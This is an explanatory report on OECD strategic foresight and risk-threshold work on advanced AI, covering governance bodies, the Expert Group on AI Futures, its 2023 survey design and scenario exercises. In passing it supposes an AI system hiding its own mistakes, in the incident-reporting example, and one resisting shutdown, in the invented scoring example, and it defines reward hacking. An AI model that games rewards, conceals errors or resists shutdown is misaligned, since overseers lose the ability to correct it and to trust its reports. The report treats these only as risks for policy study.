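# OECD foresight and risk-threshold work on advanced AI

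## What the OECD is and which parts of it work on the future of AI

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental organisation of 38 countries, founded in 1961 and based in Paris. Its staff collect comparable statistics, review national policies and help governments write common standards in fields such as tax, trade, education and the environment. Since 2022 they have also been asking experts about the future of advanced AI, meaning highly capable models or systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. They ask what such systems could do, which risks governments should act on, and at what points a system should trigger extra checks.

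### How an organisation without sanctions has influence

Member governments run the OECD through a Council, in which each country has one representative. The OECD says the Council decides by consensus, so a text that one government cannot accept will normally change or stall. Below the Council, more than 300 committees and other bodies bring national officials and outside specialists together to compare policies and develop standards, according to the OECD's *Organisational structure*. A Secretariat of more than 3,500 economists, lawyers, statisticians and other staff does the daily work.

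The Council mainly adopts Decisions and Recommendations. A Decision is legally binding on every member that did not abstain when the Council adopted it, though there is no penalty for breaking it. A Recommendation is not legally binding; the OECD calls it a political commitment and expects the governments that sign up to it, the "Adherents", to do their best to carry it out. Instituto Talanoa's *Enhancing Brazil's environmental regulatory effectiveness* (2023), a think-tank brief on environmental rules, attributes the force of all these instruments to peer pressure, which works through published comparisons of how each country performs. It adds that the effect varies greatly from member to member.

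Member countries put pressure on one another through peer review, a formal procedure in which they examine each other's policies. Woodward's scholarly account of how the OECD works treats peer review as the heart of the "OECD way". Countries that want to join face stronger pressure to follow OECD texts, even non-binding ones. According to the OECD's *Members and partners*, committees examine each candidate's willingness and ability to implement the organisation's legal instruments, and these reviews often end in a list of changes to make.

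### The AI Principles

The OECD's central text on AI is the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), commonly known as the AI Principles. It began with an informal group of over 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions, civil society and universities, who met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. A committee of government delegates turned their output into a draft, and ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. A month later, G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from the Recommendation.

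Five of its provisions address everyone who develops or operates AI:

- benefits for people and the planet, including sustainable and widely shared growth
- respect for human rights, democracy and the law
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

Another five address governments and cover research funding, the wider AI ecosystem, the policy environment, skills and jobs, and international co-operation. The Council revised the definition of an AI system in 2023 and updated the text more broadly in May 2024. That year, the OECD reviewed its own standard and concluded that the Principles are a significant and useful reference for national policymaking.

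The safety provision matters most for the later work on advanced AI. In it, governments agreed that AI systems should not pose "unreasonable" safety or security risks. They did not settle how much risk is unreasonable, who should measure it, or what a developer should do on reaching that level. One can read much of the OECD's subsequent work on thresholds as an attempt to find out whether unreasonable risk can be defined numerically.

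### Who does what

The Digital Policy Committee, which answers to the Council, is responsible for AI. In 2022 it created the Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO), where government delegates discuss AI policy and oversee how countries put the Principles into practice. In the OECD's timeline of its AI work, "AIGO" also stands for the 2018–19 expert group that scoped the Principles. From here on, the abbreviation means only the working party.

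Two parts of the Secretariat share the work on AI's future. One is the Division for AI and Emerging Digital Technologies, which was previously a unit within a larger digital-economy division. Sara Rendtorff-Smith has led it since January 2026, according to her OECD profile. The division's main public outlet is the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, a website launched in February 2020 with data on AI trends and a database of AI policies from almost 70 countries. AIGO sets the observatory's direction.

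The other is the Strategic Foresight Unit, which is part of the Office of the Secretary-General and so is outside the AI policy hierarchy. Strategic foresight is the structured study of several possible futures, rather than the prediction of one, to improve decisions made today. In the talk *Strategic Foresight in Geopolitics*, the unit's head, Kierzenkowski (2026), listed three priorities for it: to strengthen foresight within the OECD, to help governments build their own capacity, and to apply foresight to the organisation's priorities and to global debates. AI is one of several subjects the unit works on, and the same talk covered projects on the future of gold and on the governance of technologies for cooling the earth.

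The OECD.AI Network of Experts, an informal body created in 2020, gives both units outside advice, mainly through smaller expert groups. One of these, the Expert Group on AI Futures, has members from government, business, universities and civil society. According to the OECD's concept note for the group, it comes under both the observatory and the foresight unit, and its subjects include the milestones, risks and benefits of advanced AI and possible policy responses.

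Governments had a hand in the group's plan from the start. As the OECD (2023) recorded in its summary of the first meeting, the Secretariat had drawn up the plan from AIGO's feedback. Under the plan the experts would:

1. take stock of possible future risks, benefits and policies;
2. choose the most important;
3. develop scenarios around them;
4. look for gaps in current governance;
5. write recommendations for governments to review.

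The experts can therefore put a risk in front of governments, but they cannot commit any government to act on it.

### GPAI and the wider membership

France and Canada announced the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) in 2019 as a separate initiative to connect policymakers with AI researchers. It began work in 2020 with fifteen founding members and a secretariat at the OECD. In July 2024, at a summit in New Delhi, GPAI and the OECD merged their AI work under the GPAI name. The OECD (2024) counted 44 countries in the new partnership: its own 38 members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, bringing the total to 46. The European Union also takes part.

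According to the OECD's *Future of GPAI and the GPAI Secretariat* (2024), all these countries have equal standing on AI whether or not they belong to the OECD, although the partnership follows the OECD's rules of procedure. GPAI has a Council of ministers and senior stakeholders. Its main working body, the Plenary, meets twice a year to approve the work programme and endorse policy outputs. New members need the consensus of existing ones. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, they must also pay annual dues of EUR 20,000 and, here too, adhere to the AI Principles, even though these are non-binding.

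The merger gave more governments a say over the Expert Group's agenda. According to the OECD (2024) summary of the group's November 2024 meeting, GPAI delegates were welcome to attend, and GPAI members were reviewing the project proposals for 2025 in parallel.

Science|Business (2024), a news outlet on research policy, reported that the merger was partly meant to bring more developing countries into the debate, and saw it as a sign that a global consensus on AI is hard to reach. China, one of the two leading AI powers, belongs to neither body. It is one of the OECD's five "Key Partners", which join policy discussions and supply data but are not members, so it is not among the governments that make decisions.

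### How much weight each kind of document carries

Documents attributed to "the OECD" differ greatly in standing. Recommendations have the highest standing. Government delegates negotiate the wording, the Council adopts it by consensus, and Adherents make a political commitment that others can hold them to. The wording is cautious because every member has to accept every line.

A published OECD paper is the work of the Secretariat, and the Secretary-General takes responsibility for it. A standard disclaimer states that the opinions do not necessarily reflect the official views of member countries, as in *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), by the World Economic Forum and the OECD. Members do oversee the foresight unit's AI work through the relevant committees, according to the OECD's *Anticipating and managing emerging global transformations*, so delegates can object even where no government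 endorses the result. The OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024), the main product of the Expert Group's first year, is a paper of this type. The Expert Group's views informed it, but it is not a joint statement signed by each expert.

Meeting summaries carry even less weight. The Expert Group meets under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it, and the Secretariat publishes a summary without names. These summaries are good evidence that somebody raised a point but poor evidence of how many people held it. The summary of the first meeting, for instance, sorts opinions into areas of convergence and divergence and reports what "some experts" thought, without giving numbers.

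A blog post on OECD.AI represents only its authors' views. The July 2023 post in which the three co-chairs announced the Expert Group ends with an OECD disclaimer to that effect.

These differences matter most for the most serious risks, because the bluntest wording tends to appear in the documents with the least standing. The co-chairs' blog post listed an "inability to control superhuman intelligence" among possible future risks. Governments agreed on much milder language in the Recommendation, which refers to systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". A citation that omits the document type can make an expert's worry look like the agreed position of 38 governments.

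GPAI's ministerial documents also differ in how much agreement they represent. In the New Delhi declaration of July 2024, GPAI ministers jointly acknowledged emerging risks from AI, "particularly advanced AI systems" (GPAI, 2024). The ministerial meeting of February 2026 produced a summary statement by the co-chairs (GPAI, 2026). In diplomatic practice, a chairs' summary records what the chairs took from a discussion and does not need every minister's agreement.

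### Terms

Compute means computing power, either a country's capacity, in the form of the specialised chips and data centres available there, or the amount of calculation used to train a single model. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a basic arithmetic step. The OECD's work uses the word in both senses, and you can infer little about one from a figure for the other.

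A threshold is a point, set in advance, above which additional mitigations are needed. Mitigations are measures that reduce a risk, such as stricter testing or limits on who may use a model.

Alignment means making an AI system's objectives and behaviour match what people intend and value. One small-scale alignment failure is "reward hacking", in which a system that learns from rewards finds a way to collect the reward without doing what its designers wanted.

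Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Poor alignment is a separate problem that can lead to loss of control. A badly aligned chatbot, for example, is still under control if its operator can switch it off at any moment.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large-scale harm, such as mass deaths or the collapse of essential systems. Existential risk is the extreme case, which threatens humanity's survival or future. Neither requires people to lose control of an AI system, since a person could cause a catastrophe with one that follows instructions exactly.

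The concept note for the Expert Group also uses the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), meaning a possible future point at which AI outperforms people at a wide variety of activities. It acknowledges that views differ on whether and when this will happen. The term "advanced AI" is broader and does not depend on AGI being reached.

### Main dates

- October 2022: the AI unit and the Strategic Foresight Unit hold a closed expert workshop on future risks from AI.
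- July 2023: the Expert Group on AI Futures meets for the first time.
- July to October 2024: the OECD runs a public consultation and an expert survey on thresholds for advanced AI.
- November 2024: the OECD publishes its report on future AI risks, benefits and policy priorities.
- August 2025: the OECD publishes its paper on the threshold survey.
- 2026: the OECD publishes scenarios for AI up to 2030.

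## Strategic foresight and anticipatory governance as OECD methods

The OECD's *Strategic Foresight for Better Policies* (2019), a short guide for senior officials, treats a scenario as good if it helps people make policies that work in different futures. Accuracy is the wrong test because strategic foresight does not try to predict. Officials can therefore use scenarios to discuss events for which nobody has a trustworthy probability, such as loss of control over an AI system. But a scenario can hardly be wrong, so readers have to judge the exercise by how well people ran it.

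A typical exercise has five steps: scanning for signs of change, choosing the uncertain drivers, building contrasting scenarios, testing policies against each scenario, and working back from a desired future.

### From signals to scenarios

Horizon scanning is the search for early signs of change and their possible consequences. Staff read research and older futures studies and survey experts to compile a long list of signals. Polchar's OECD working paper, *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks*, adds patent analysis, crowd forecasting (pooling many people's predictions) and generative AI to the usual methods.

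These lists tend to reflect what the participants already believe. In its 2019 guide, the OECD warns that disruptive change mostly comes from outside the system under study, and that a quick summary of existing analysis will not produce new insight. The OECD's *Anticipatory Innovation Governance Model in Finland* describes the same habit in governments, where officials gravitate towards futures they can quantify and ministries often research only what is immediately relevant to them.

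The next step is to shorten the list. Slow, nearly certain trends, such as an ageing population, belong in every scenario. The drivers worth keeping are those with large effects and uncertain outcomes. For AI, one such driver is whether a few companies control the most capable models or anyone can download and run them. Two drivers with two outcomes each make a grid of four scenarios. The organisers have a lot of hidden influence at this step, because anything they leave out stays the same in all four scenarios and nobody discusses it.

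Each world then becomes a short story about who builds AI, who uses it and what has gone wrong. The OECD planned from the start for the Expert Group to use scenarios in this way. The most common mistake is to ask which story is most likely. A group that settles on one ends up with a single, poor forecast, because nobody estimated its probability. The OECD tries to prevent this in its newest general guidance, the *Strategic Foresight Toolkit for Resilient Public Policy* (2025), which presents 25 possible disruptions for 2030 to 2050 with the warning that they "are not predictions".

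Organisers may also drop futures that would embarrass their own government. Prítyi, Docherty and Lavery (2021), in *Foresight and Anticipatory Governance in Practice*, drew on interviews with foresight practitioners and concluded that teams often need uncomfortable scenarios to expose hidden assumptions. To keep such scenarios in, a team needs either some independence or leaders who understand the purpose of the exercise. The OECD has written at least one, "Vulnerable World". As described on Apolitical, a website for public servants, humanity in this scenario faces several existential threats and needs near-perfect global cooperation to protect its common interests.

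### Mandatory incident reporting in two futures

Suppose a minister wants a law requiring AI developers to report serious incidents to a regulator within three days. Her officials write two scenarios for 2032 and follow the UK government's workshop worksheet, *Policy Stress-testing*. They introduce the scenarios, test the policy against each one, and then review the findings.

In one scenario, four companies run nearly all advanced AI on their own servers and sell access to it. The regulator knows whom to ask, and the companies keep detailed records. But they use their best models internally for months before releasing them, and a fault in a released model reaches every customer within an hour.

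In the other scenario, anyone can download a model almost as capable as the best. Thousands of small firms modify these models and run them on their own machines. The original developer never learns how the modified models behave, and a firm with no safety staff may not recognise an incident.

| Design choice in the law | Four companies run the models | Thousands of firms run modified copies |
|---|---|---|
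| The duty falls on the developer | Works, since the developer holds the records | Fails, since the developer cannot see what happens |
| The law covers only products on the market | Misses accidents during internal use | Covers most cases |
| Reports are due within three days | Too slow for a fault that hits everyone at once | Hard for a small firm to meet |
| Outsiders may also report | A check on the companies | Probably the main source of reports |

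The minister learns, with little effort, that her draft depends on the first future occurring. It would hold up better across both futures if it placed a duty on whoever operates the system, required a short early notice followed by a full report, and included a channel for victims and researchers.

She does not learn which future is more likely, how many incidents the law would catch, or whether the cost to small firms is worth paying. The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies' *Toolkit for Applied Strategic Foresight* says that foresight "cannot tell you when to act, or exactly what to do". The stress test also covers only the failures that its designers imagined. Both scenarios assume that somebody notices the incident. If an AI system caused harm that looked like ordinary human error, or concealed its own mistakes, the law could pass both tests and still produce no reports.

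In back-casting, officials describe the result they want and work out what has to happen first. For example, the goal might be that by 2032 regulators in many countries receive comparable incident reports in time to warn one another. Comparable reports need a common definition of an incident, and a workable definition needs experience with real reports, so a voluntary trial has to start years before the deadline. The exercise produces a sequence of dated steps that a ministry can use. Its main weakness is that participants can describe the desired future in such agreeable terms that the description hides their disagreements, for instance over whether the public may read the reports.

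### The Collingridge dilemma and the 2024 Framework

The minister also has a timing problem. If she acts now, her officials must define an incident before they have seen many, but if she waits, companies may build their systems without the records that reporting requires. Winickoff (2023), in a presentation on the OECD's technology work, described this general problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, the full consequences of a technology may not be apparent, so rules can be misguided or hold back innovation for no benefit. Once the technology is part of everyday life, changing course is expensive, difficult and slow.

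The OECD's fullest treatment of anticipatory governance is its *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024), which covers AI alongside synthetic biology, neurotechnology, quantum technologies and advanced materials. In the 2019 guide, "anticipatory governance" meant building foresight into every part of government. The Framework uses the term more broadly. It has five elements, and foresight is one component of the second.

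| Element | What a government should do |
|---|---|
| Guiding values | Start from values that liberal democracies share, debate which ones matter for the technology at hand, and apply them from research funding through to regulation |
| Strategic intelligence | Scan for important technologies, judge how worrying each is and how ripe for governance, then study its risks and possible futures with a wider group |
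| Stakeholder engagement | Involve citizens, researchers and firms early, and keep vocal vested interests from dominating |
| Agile regulation | Review rules in repeated cycles, run supervised trials, regulate by outcome, and use standards and codes of conduct alongside law |
| International cooperation | Hold forward-looking talks in inclusive forums, agree on what counts as evidence, and develop shared norms and technical standards |

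Together these elements ease the dilemma by letting a government begin with measures that are easy to reverse, such as a code of conduct or a trial, and tighten them as evidence comes in. The OECD calls this "getting ahead" of technology rather than managing its risks. Science|Business interpreted this as a move away from the arguably more laissez-faire approach of the 1990s and 2000s.

The Framework has no rule for when the soft phase should end. The closest thing to one is the assessment of ripeness, which helps officials organise their judgement along six dimensions but does not set a point at which they must act. A threshold does set such a point, which is a good reason to want one for advanced AI. The Framework also gives little guidance on what to do when values conflict, for instance when a safety test delays a useful medicine. It recommends fair processes for setting priorities and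 leaves the choice to those processes.

The Framework's formal standing is modest. According to the OECD (2024), science ministers "welcomed" it at a meeting in April 2024, while representatives of more than 50 countries and international organisations adhered to a separate declaration. The OECD has since applied it mainly in the life sciences. The OECD's web page *Anticipatory governance of emerging technologies* presents a neurotechnology toolkit built on the five elements and a tool for assessing health technologies, developed with the World Health Organization. The OECD's *Anticipatory governance for responsible innovation in synthetic biology* uses the same elements to compare national policies.

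AI is a less natural fit because it is no longer an early-stage technology. Governments already have principles for it and are drafting regulation, so the OECD expects the remaining work to be more about filling gaps and coordinating.

### Two older Recommendations

Governments had accepted parts of this approach before 2024, in texts with higher standing. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on the Governance of Critical Risks* (2014) covers the threats and hazards of greatest strategic significance, judged by their probability and how badly they would disrupt a country. Its examples include earthquakes, industrial accidents, terrorist attacks and pandemics. It calls on members to develop horizon scanning, risk assessment and early warning, to ensure the results "feed directly into timely decision making", and to prepare for unforeseen crises.

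A catastrophe caused by advanced AI could fit this definition even though no one can calculate its probability with any confidence, because members should weigh a risk's plausibility as well as its likelihood and impact.

When the OECD reviewed the 2014 text, it found that the COVID-19 pandemic had shown that governments were not using their risk analyses to decide where to invest in preparedness. It asked them to use foresight tools and horizon scanning to better understand newer risks, including AI. A companion document, the OECD's *Framework on Management of Emerging Critical Risks*, sets out seven steps for risks that are highly uncertain and cross borders. They include exercises to check whether the gaps officials have identified are real and whether the proposed solutions work. The OECD (2026) held a public consultation on a revised Recommendation in January and February 2026. The draft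 still needed approval from the Public Governance Committee and adoption by the Council.

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council for Agile Regulatory Governance to Harness Innovation* (2021) covers how governments write and update rules. It recommends systematic horizon scanning and scenario analysis, with clear mandates for the bodies that do them. It also favours outcome-based rules, supervised experiments, and non-binding approaches where a government can monitor the results.

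The 2021 text cautions that more flexible rules can give officials more discretion, so governments need broad public engagement and close monitoring to show that their decisions are trustworthy. In the incident-reporting example, a regulator free to redefine "serious incident" each year could keep up with the technology, but it could also quietly exclude cases that companies find awkward.

### Whether foresight changes decisions

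A common criticism of foresight is that officials find it interesting but don't act on it. Some of the best evidence for this comes from the OECD's own research. In 2020 and 2021 it assessed Finland and found a considerable "impact gap", even though the country has one of the most advanced foresight systems in the world. Finland had plenty of futures work, but officials lacked the time to absorb it and short-term tasks took precedence. Budgets reinforced the divisions between ministries, and the most complex problems lasted longer than a government's four-year term. *Towards anticipatory governance guidelines for public sector organisations* (Tõnurist and Orlik, 2025) reports that few governments use anticipatory governance systematically, and that those processes have too little connection to policymaking.

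Arrangements in some governments show that foresight can reach the people who make decisions. In Singapore, Prítyi and colleagues reported, a foresight unit in the finance ministry has a mandate to build futures work into the budget process. Finland's government produces a futures report every four years, with parliament involved, and political parties can draw on it for their election platforms. Canada's central foresight body reports to a committee of the country's most senior civil servants. The evidence that these arrangements change what decision-makers do is weaker. Much of the information comes from foresight practitioners, and Prítyi and colleagues acknowledged that their interviewees were not a representative sample.

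Better proof of foresight's impact would be hard to get, because an evaluator would have to work out what a government would have done without the exercise. The UK government's *The Futures Toolkit* notes that the benefit is often a bad idea avoided, which leaves little trace. It attributes impact to having decision-makers take part in the process rather than handing them a final report. Estonia's parliamentary Foresight Centre goes further than most by comparing its old scenarios with what later happened. This is useful, though it comes close to grading scenarios as if they were forecasts.

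### The Global Strategy Group's AI scenarios

The OECD has presented AI scenarios to decision-makers. Its Global Strategy Group, an informal forum on long-term questions, met on 15 and 16 October 2024, chaired by Canada and Greece, to discuss the futures of global AI governance, with a focus on emerging and developing economies. According to the OECD (2024), the first part of the meeting included candidate countries, GPAI members, other non-members, and business and trade union representatives. OECD members then met separately to discuss what the scenarios implied for the organisation. According to the OECD summary of the Expert Group's meeting a month later, Michael Schönstein told members that the scenarios they had developed and discussed had been a key input.

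The four scenarios were based on a grid with two dimensions, "safety and responsibility" and "inclusion and access". In the OECD description, the ideal future achieves both, two others put one ahead of the other, and the worst achieves neither. Scenario grids normally use uncertainties that governments cannot settle for themselves, but these dimensions are goals that governments can choose to pursue. The grid therefore ranks the futures from best to worst, and the right answer, to pursue both goals, is clear before discussion begins. The grid may still have helped countries that fear unsafe AI and countries that fear exclusion from it to see each other's concerns. However, it was poorly suited to finding surprises, and it left out the speed of AI progress, an obvious candidate for an uncertain driver.

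The OECD says the discussions "helped shape the strategic direction" of its AI work, but it does not name a decision that resulted from them. Because the meeting took place under the Chatham House Rule, outsiders cannot trace which arguments influenced which governments.

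## Who sat on the Expert Group and how their judgements were collected

The Expert Group on AI Futures supplied the scenarios that fed into the Global Strategy Group's meeting. The Expert Group had 54 members from at least 21 countries when it first met on 13 July 2023. About a third were women, a share the OECD said it would try to raise. By June 2024 the group had more than 65 members.

The Expert Group has three co-chairs. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, where he directs the Centre for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence. Francesca Rossi leads IBM's work on AI ethics. Michael Schönstein is a German official who moved from the labour ministry to the Federal Chancellery in the group's first months.

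### How the organisers chose the members

The co-chairs and the Secretariat appear to have invited members rather than advertised for them. The OECD announced the co-chairs shortly after a conference in late March 2023 (OECD, *WIPS AI Foresight Session Summary*, 2023). By April, the co-chairs were setting up the group with the Secretariat and AIGO (OECD, *Summary Expert Forum on Generative AI and AI Foresight*, 2023). Candidates for membership then took part in an online roundtable on 31 May (OECD, *Generative AI Expert Meeting May 2023 Summary*, 2023). Pam Dixon, who runs a privacy non-profit, joined by invitation (World Privacy Forum, *OECD.AI Expert Group on AI Futures*).

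In their announcement on the OECD site, the co-chairs said they had sought variety in gender, geography, subject, technical or policy experience, and "positions on current debates in the AI community". Picking people who disagree makes for better discussions, but any average of their opinions depends partly on how many people the organisers took from each camp, so it is not an estimate of what AI specialists in general think.

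### Who came and who was missing

The OECD summary of the first meeting lists 54 participants. The group had the same number of members, but this is not the membership list, because five of those listed were OECD staff or advisers. Of the other 49, 17 worked for universities or research institutes and 16 for think tanks, non-profits, foundations or professional associations. Nine came from companies, six (about an eighth) from governments or the European Commission, and one was independent. Some of these labels are debatable, since several policy institutes sit inside universities, but reclassifying a few people would not change the overall balance much.

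Thirty-one of the 49 worked for organisations based in the United States or the United Kingdom, eleven for organisations based elsewhere in Europe, three for organisations in Japan, and one each for organisations in Canada, Israel and Australia. That makes about thirteen countries, so the official figure of 21 probably counts nationalities or includes members who did not attend.

Nobody on the list worked for an organisation based in Africa, Latin America, China, India or South Korea, although South Korea and four Latin American countries belong to the OECD. Trade unions were missing too, even though they had helped to scope the AI Principles. Some members raised the geographical problem at that first meeting and warned against the OECD making standards that developing countries merely adopt.

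Staff from OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft attended the July meeting, but none of the four companies is listed among the participants in September, when the group discussed the early survey results. Their staff may still have filled in the questionnaire.

National security was also not central to the group's discussions, as a member pointed out in June 2024. According to the OECD summary, the Secretariat replied that defence is outside the organisation's remit, which limits what it can recommend.

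### Seven meetings

The OECD's *AI Futures* page lists five preparatory events before the group first met. The earliest was a roundtable with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2022 on what AI might look like in 2032. These are the group's meetings up to March 2025:

| Date | Main business |
|---|---|
| 13 July 2023 | Members discuss the plan and hear about a possible questionnaire |
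| 18 and 20 September 2023 | Members review early survey results, in two sessions to suit different time zones |
| 9 November 2023 | Scenario exercise, recorded on video |
| Between November 2023 and June 2024 | Fourth meeting |
| 25 June 2024 | Members review the first year and propose topics for the second |
| 14 November 2024 | Members hear preliminary results on thresholds and choose to concentrate on scenarios |
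| 17 March 2025 | Work starts on AI capabilities and AI agents |

The OECD page that collects summaries of the group's meetings has none for the fourth. The OECD concept note set out 90-minute meetings every six to eight weeks, but the group met seven times in twenty months, or about once every three months.

The organisers needed a questionnaire to find out what each member thought about dozens of separate risks. A 90-minute discussion among 54 people allows 100 seconds each, which is enough to raise ideas and arguments but not to cover every risk. Under the Chatham House Rule, the summaries also rarely show how many people held a view.

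### How the 2023 survey worked

The Secretariat drafted a list from its own research and earlier events, then asked members to comment and suggest additions in their own time. The final list, completed before any scoring, had 131 items. According to the OECD's summary of the September meeting, 43 were future risks, 21 were future benefits and 67 were "solutions", meaning policies that governments could adopt.

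The survey opened in August 2023. Members scored each item from 0 to 10 for importance and for actionability. For importance, they judged how important it is for governments to focus on the item, given the size and probability of its possible effects. For actionability, they judged how much difference a group of like-minded countries could make over the next 10 to 20 years, assuming the political will existed.

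The OECD attached descriptions to some of the numbers so that members would use the scales in a similar way:

| Score | Importance | Actionability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not important at all for governments and the international community | Governments have no meaningful way to act, even collectively |
| 2 | Of marginal importance | |
| 4 | Somewhat important | |
| 5 | | Like-minded governments have some influence, but success may be partial, uncertain or unusually demanding |
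| 6 | Important, but not among the most important issues | |
| 8 | Among the most important issues | |
| 10 | The most important issue | Like-minded governments could almost certainly achieve nearly everything on their own |

The importance scale does not separate likelihood from severity, a distinction that matters a great deal for catastrophic risk. A member who thinks loss of control is very unlikely but would be a disaster could reasonably answer 7, and so could one who thinks it is fairly likely but would do limited damage. The scores alone would not show that the two members disagree about the facts, or which facts they disagree about.

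A score of 10 was described as "the most important issue", which can apply to only one item, but the instructions did not limit how many items a member could rate 10. Some members probably took the wording literally and others did not, which would add noise to the averages.

The phrase "like-minded" greatly affects how actionability should be scored. If a risk can be controlled only with China's help, a careful respondent should give it a low score, however easy the technical fix is. The assumption of political will raises scores, since it removes what is often the main obstacle. A high score therefore means that willing allies could carry out the policy, though governments might have no intention of doing so.

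The OECD then calculated the variance of the answers to each item as a measure of disagreement. Variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, so it is zero when everyone gives the same score and rises quickly when some people are far from the rest. Finally, the Secretariat plotted every item on a chart with importance on one axis and actionability on the other, and named the four quarters:

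| | Low actionability | High actionability |
|---|---|---|
| **High importance** | "Heightened attention needed" | "Policy opportunities" |
| **Low importance** | "Not high priority" | "Nice to haves" |

Three of these names are replacements. Members originally saw "dedicated attention needed", "low-hanging fruit" and "not worth it".

### An invented example

The following scores are made up. Ten experts rate two risks, and the dividing line on both scales is at 5.

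Eight of the ten experts rate the importance of the first risk, an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, at 7, and the other two rate it at 6, giving a mean of 6.8 and a variance of 0.16. Its mean actionability score is 3.4, which places it in "heightened attention needed", a fair description of the experts' views.

The second risk is an AI system that resists being switched off. Six experts give it a 10 for importance and four give it a 2. The mean is again 6.8, and if its mean for actionability is also 3.4, it appears at the same point on the chart as the first risk. But its variance is 15.36, and no expert gave a score close to 6.8. Six consider the risk to be of the highest importance, while the other four consider it marginal and would class it as "not high priority".

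The label is now a poor guide to what a government should do. Experts agree that the power grid case is important, so an official can move on to asking why action is difficult. They are split on the system that resists shutdown, so she first needs to know why. The experts may expect different things from the technology, or they may differ only on how much weight governments should give to unlikely disasters. More research could settle the first disagreement but probably not the second.

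The mean also depends on who is in the group. If three of the worried experts were replaced with sceptics, three people would say 10 and seven would say 2, and the mean would drop to 4.4. The risk would move from the upper half of the chart to the lower half without anyone changing their mind. The same replacement could hardly change the power grid's position, because everyone agrees about that risk.

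### From 131 items to 125

By June 2024 the total had fallen from 131 items to 125, with five fewer risks and one fewer policy option. Rossi told members that the group had identified 21 benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options, according to the OECD summary. Neither that summary nor the September 2023 one contains an explanation for the change.

The Secretariat most likely merged overlapping items, though it may have dropped some. If it merged them after members had scored the list, somebody would have had to decide what score each merged risk should receive. That decision could have raised or lowered a risk's prominence, for example by turning two middling risks into one prominent one.

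In September 2023 the OECD expected to produce two reports, one on milestones, risks and benefits and the other on solutions and governance. In November 2024 it instead published a single paper, in which it narrowed the list to ten priority risks, ten priority benefits and a set of policy priorities.

The September summary omits the number of people who completed the survey and its results, because answers were still arriving. The Expert Group had between 54 and 65 members, so even a full response would have been a small sample, and small differences between neighbouring items in such a ranking mean very little.

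### What members criticised and what changed

Members generally liked the design. Most of their complaints were about what the scores could not show. The OECD's September summary sets out the complaints and some of the Secretariat's replies.

Some found the survey too long, at least for use with a wider audience. It required 262 scores, which would take about 44 minutes at ten seconds each, and ten seconds is not long to weigh the probability and size of a risk. The summary does not address this criticism.

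Some worried that people had favoured what they already knew, and thought this explained why items on AI safety had done well and why risks had scored somewhat higher than benefits. This is hard to test from the survey. Safety items might have scored highly because they were familiar, because the organisers had invited many people who work on safety, or because the experts were right. The critics suggested writing a few visions of the future to help people think beyond what they knew, and the Secretariat said that later work would rely more on scenarios.

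Others pointed out that the survey collected little information about how fast risks develop. Two risks may be equally harmful, but governments have far less chance of coping with one that develops over twenty months than with one that develops over twenty years. Neither score measures this difference directly, and the 10-to-20-year horizon for actionability could easily hide it. The Secretariat said it would run forecasting exercises that focused more on time.

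Members also feared that readers would mistake low actionability for low priority. A risk that governments cannot easily reduce may be the one that most needs research. The Secretariat promised to explain the term more clearly in its reports. The new names for the quadrants may have helped a little, since "not high priority" is less dismissive than "not worth it". However, the summary does not link the renaming to this criticism.

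One suggestion for dealing with disagreement was to repeat the survey later to see who had changed their mind, which the Secretariat said it would consider. Another was the Oxford Process, in which scholars debate a disputed question until they all accept one description of the dispute as fair. The Secretariat instead made the weaker offer of letting members review drafts, and Rossi did ask for comments on the draft report in June 2024.

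Two further suggestions received no recorded response. Some members wanted separate scores for funding and adoption, since "actionability" combines whether a policy is feasible, whether anyone will pay for it and whether anyone will use the result. Others noted that the harm from a technology depends on how well people and institutions adapt, which the survey did not specify, so each respondent had to make their own assumption.

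According to the OECD, the question came up again in November 2024, when members asked for a clear procedure for handling internal disagreements and one proposed publishing the distribution of answers instead of seeking consensus. The variance figures from 2023 were already a step in that direction. In the example above, the distribution would have shown immediately that the experts had split into two groups.

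### The November 2023 scenario exercise

Hamish Hobbs of the Strategic Foresight Unit used the early survey results to choose material for the scenarios. As he explained to members in September, he started with the 20% of items that scored highest for importance and used those that were also in the top half for actionability. From these he drew six features of a desirable future and six of an undesirable one. The undesirable features were:

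- no governance of high-risk models;
- no good technical tools for making AI safe and ethical;
- frequent misuse by malicious actors;
- international competition that drives down safety standards;
- benefits that go to a few;
- harmful concentrations of power.

This selection rule removed every item that the experts considered very important but hard to act on. In practice, low actionability became low priority, which members had warned against in the same meeting. There is a case for the rule, because the exercise was meant to find useful policies and there seems little point in rehearsing problems that governments cannot affect. But a scenario exercise is one of the few places where officials can think about such problems without needing a ready answer. Loss of control is not named among the six undesirable features, although the lack of technical tools comes close to it.

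The desirable futures were largely the reverse of the undesirable ones, with strong tools instead of missing ones and shared benefits instead of concentrated ones. It was obvious which futures were preferable, as it was in the grid that the Global Strategy Group later used. Members were to work out which policies would make the good futures more likely and the bad ones less likely.

The group held the exercise on 9 November 2023, alongside meetings of the OECD expert groups on AI incidents and on risk and accountability. Unusually, it was on the record. The OECD published a video and, according to its list of summaries, an account that attributes remarks to named speakers, so outsiders can check who argued for what, which they cannot do for the other meetings. Participants may have been less frank as a result, since a serving official is less likely to describe her own government's failures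 on camera.

### The forecasting exercise with Hypermind

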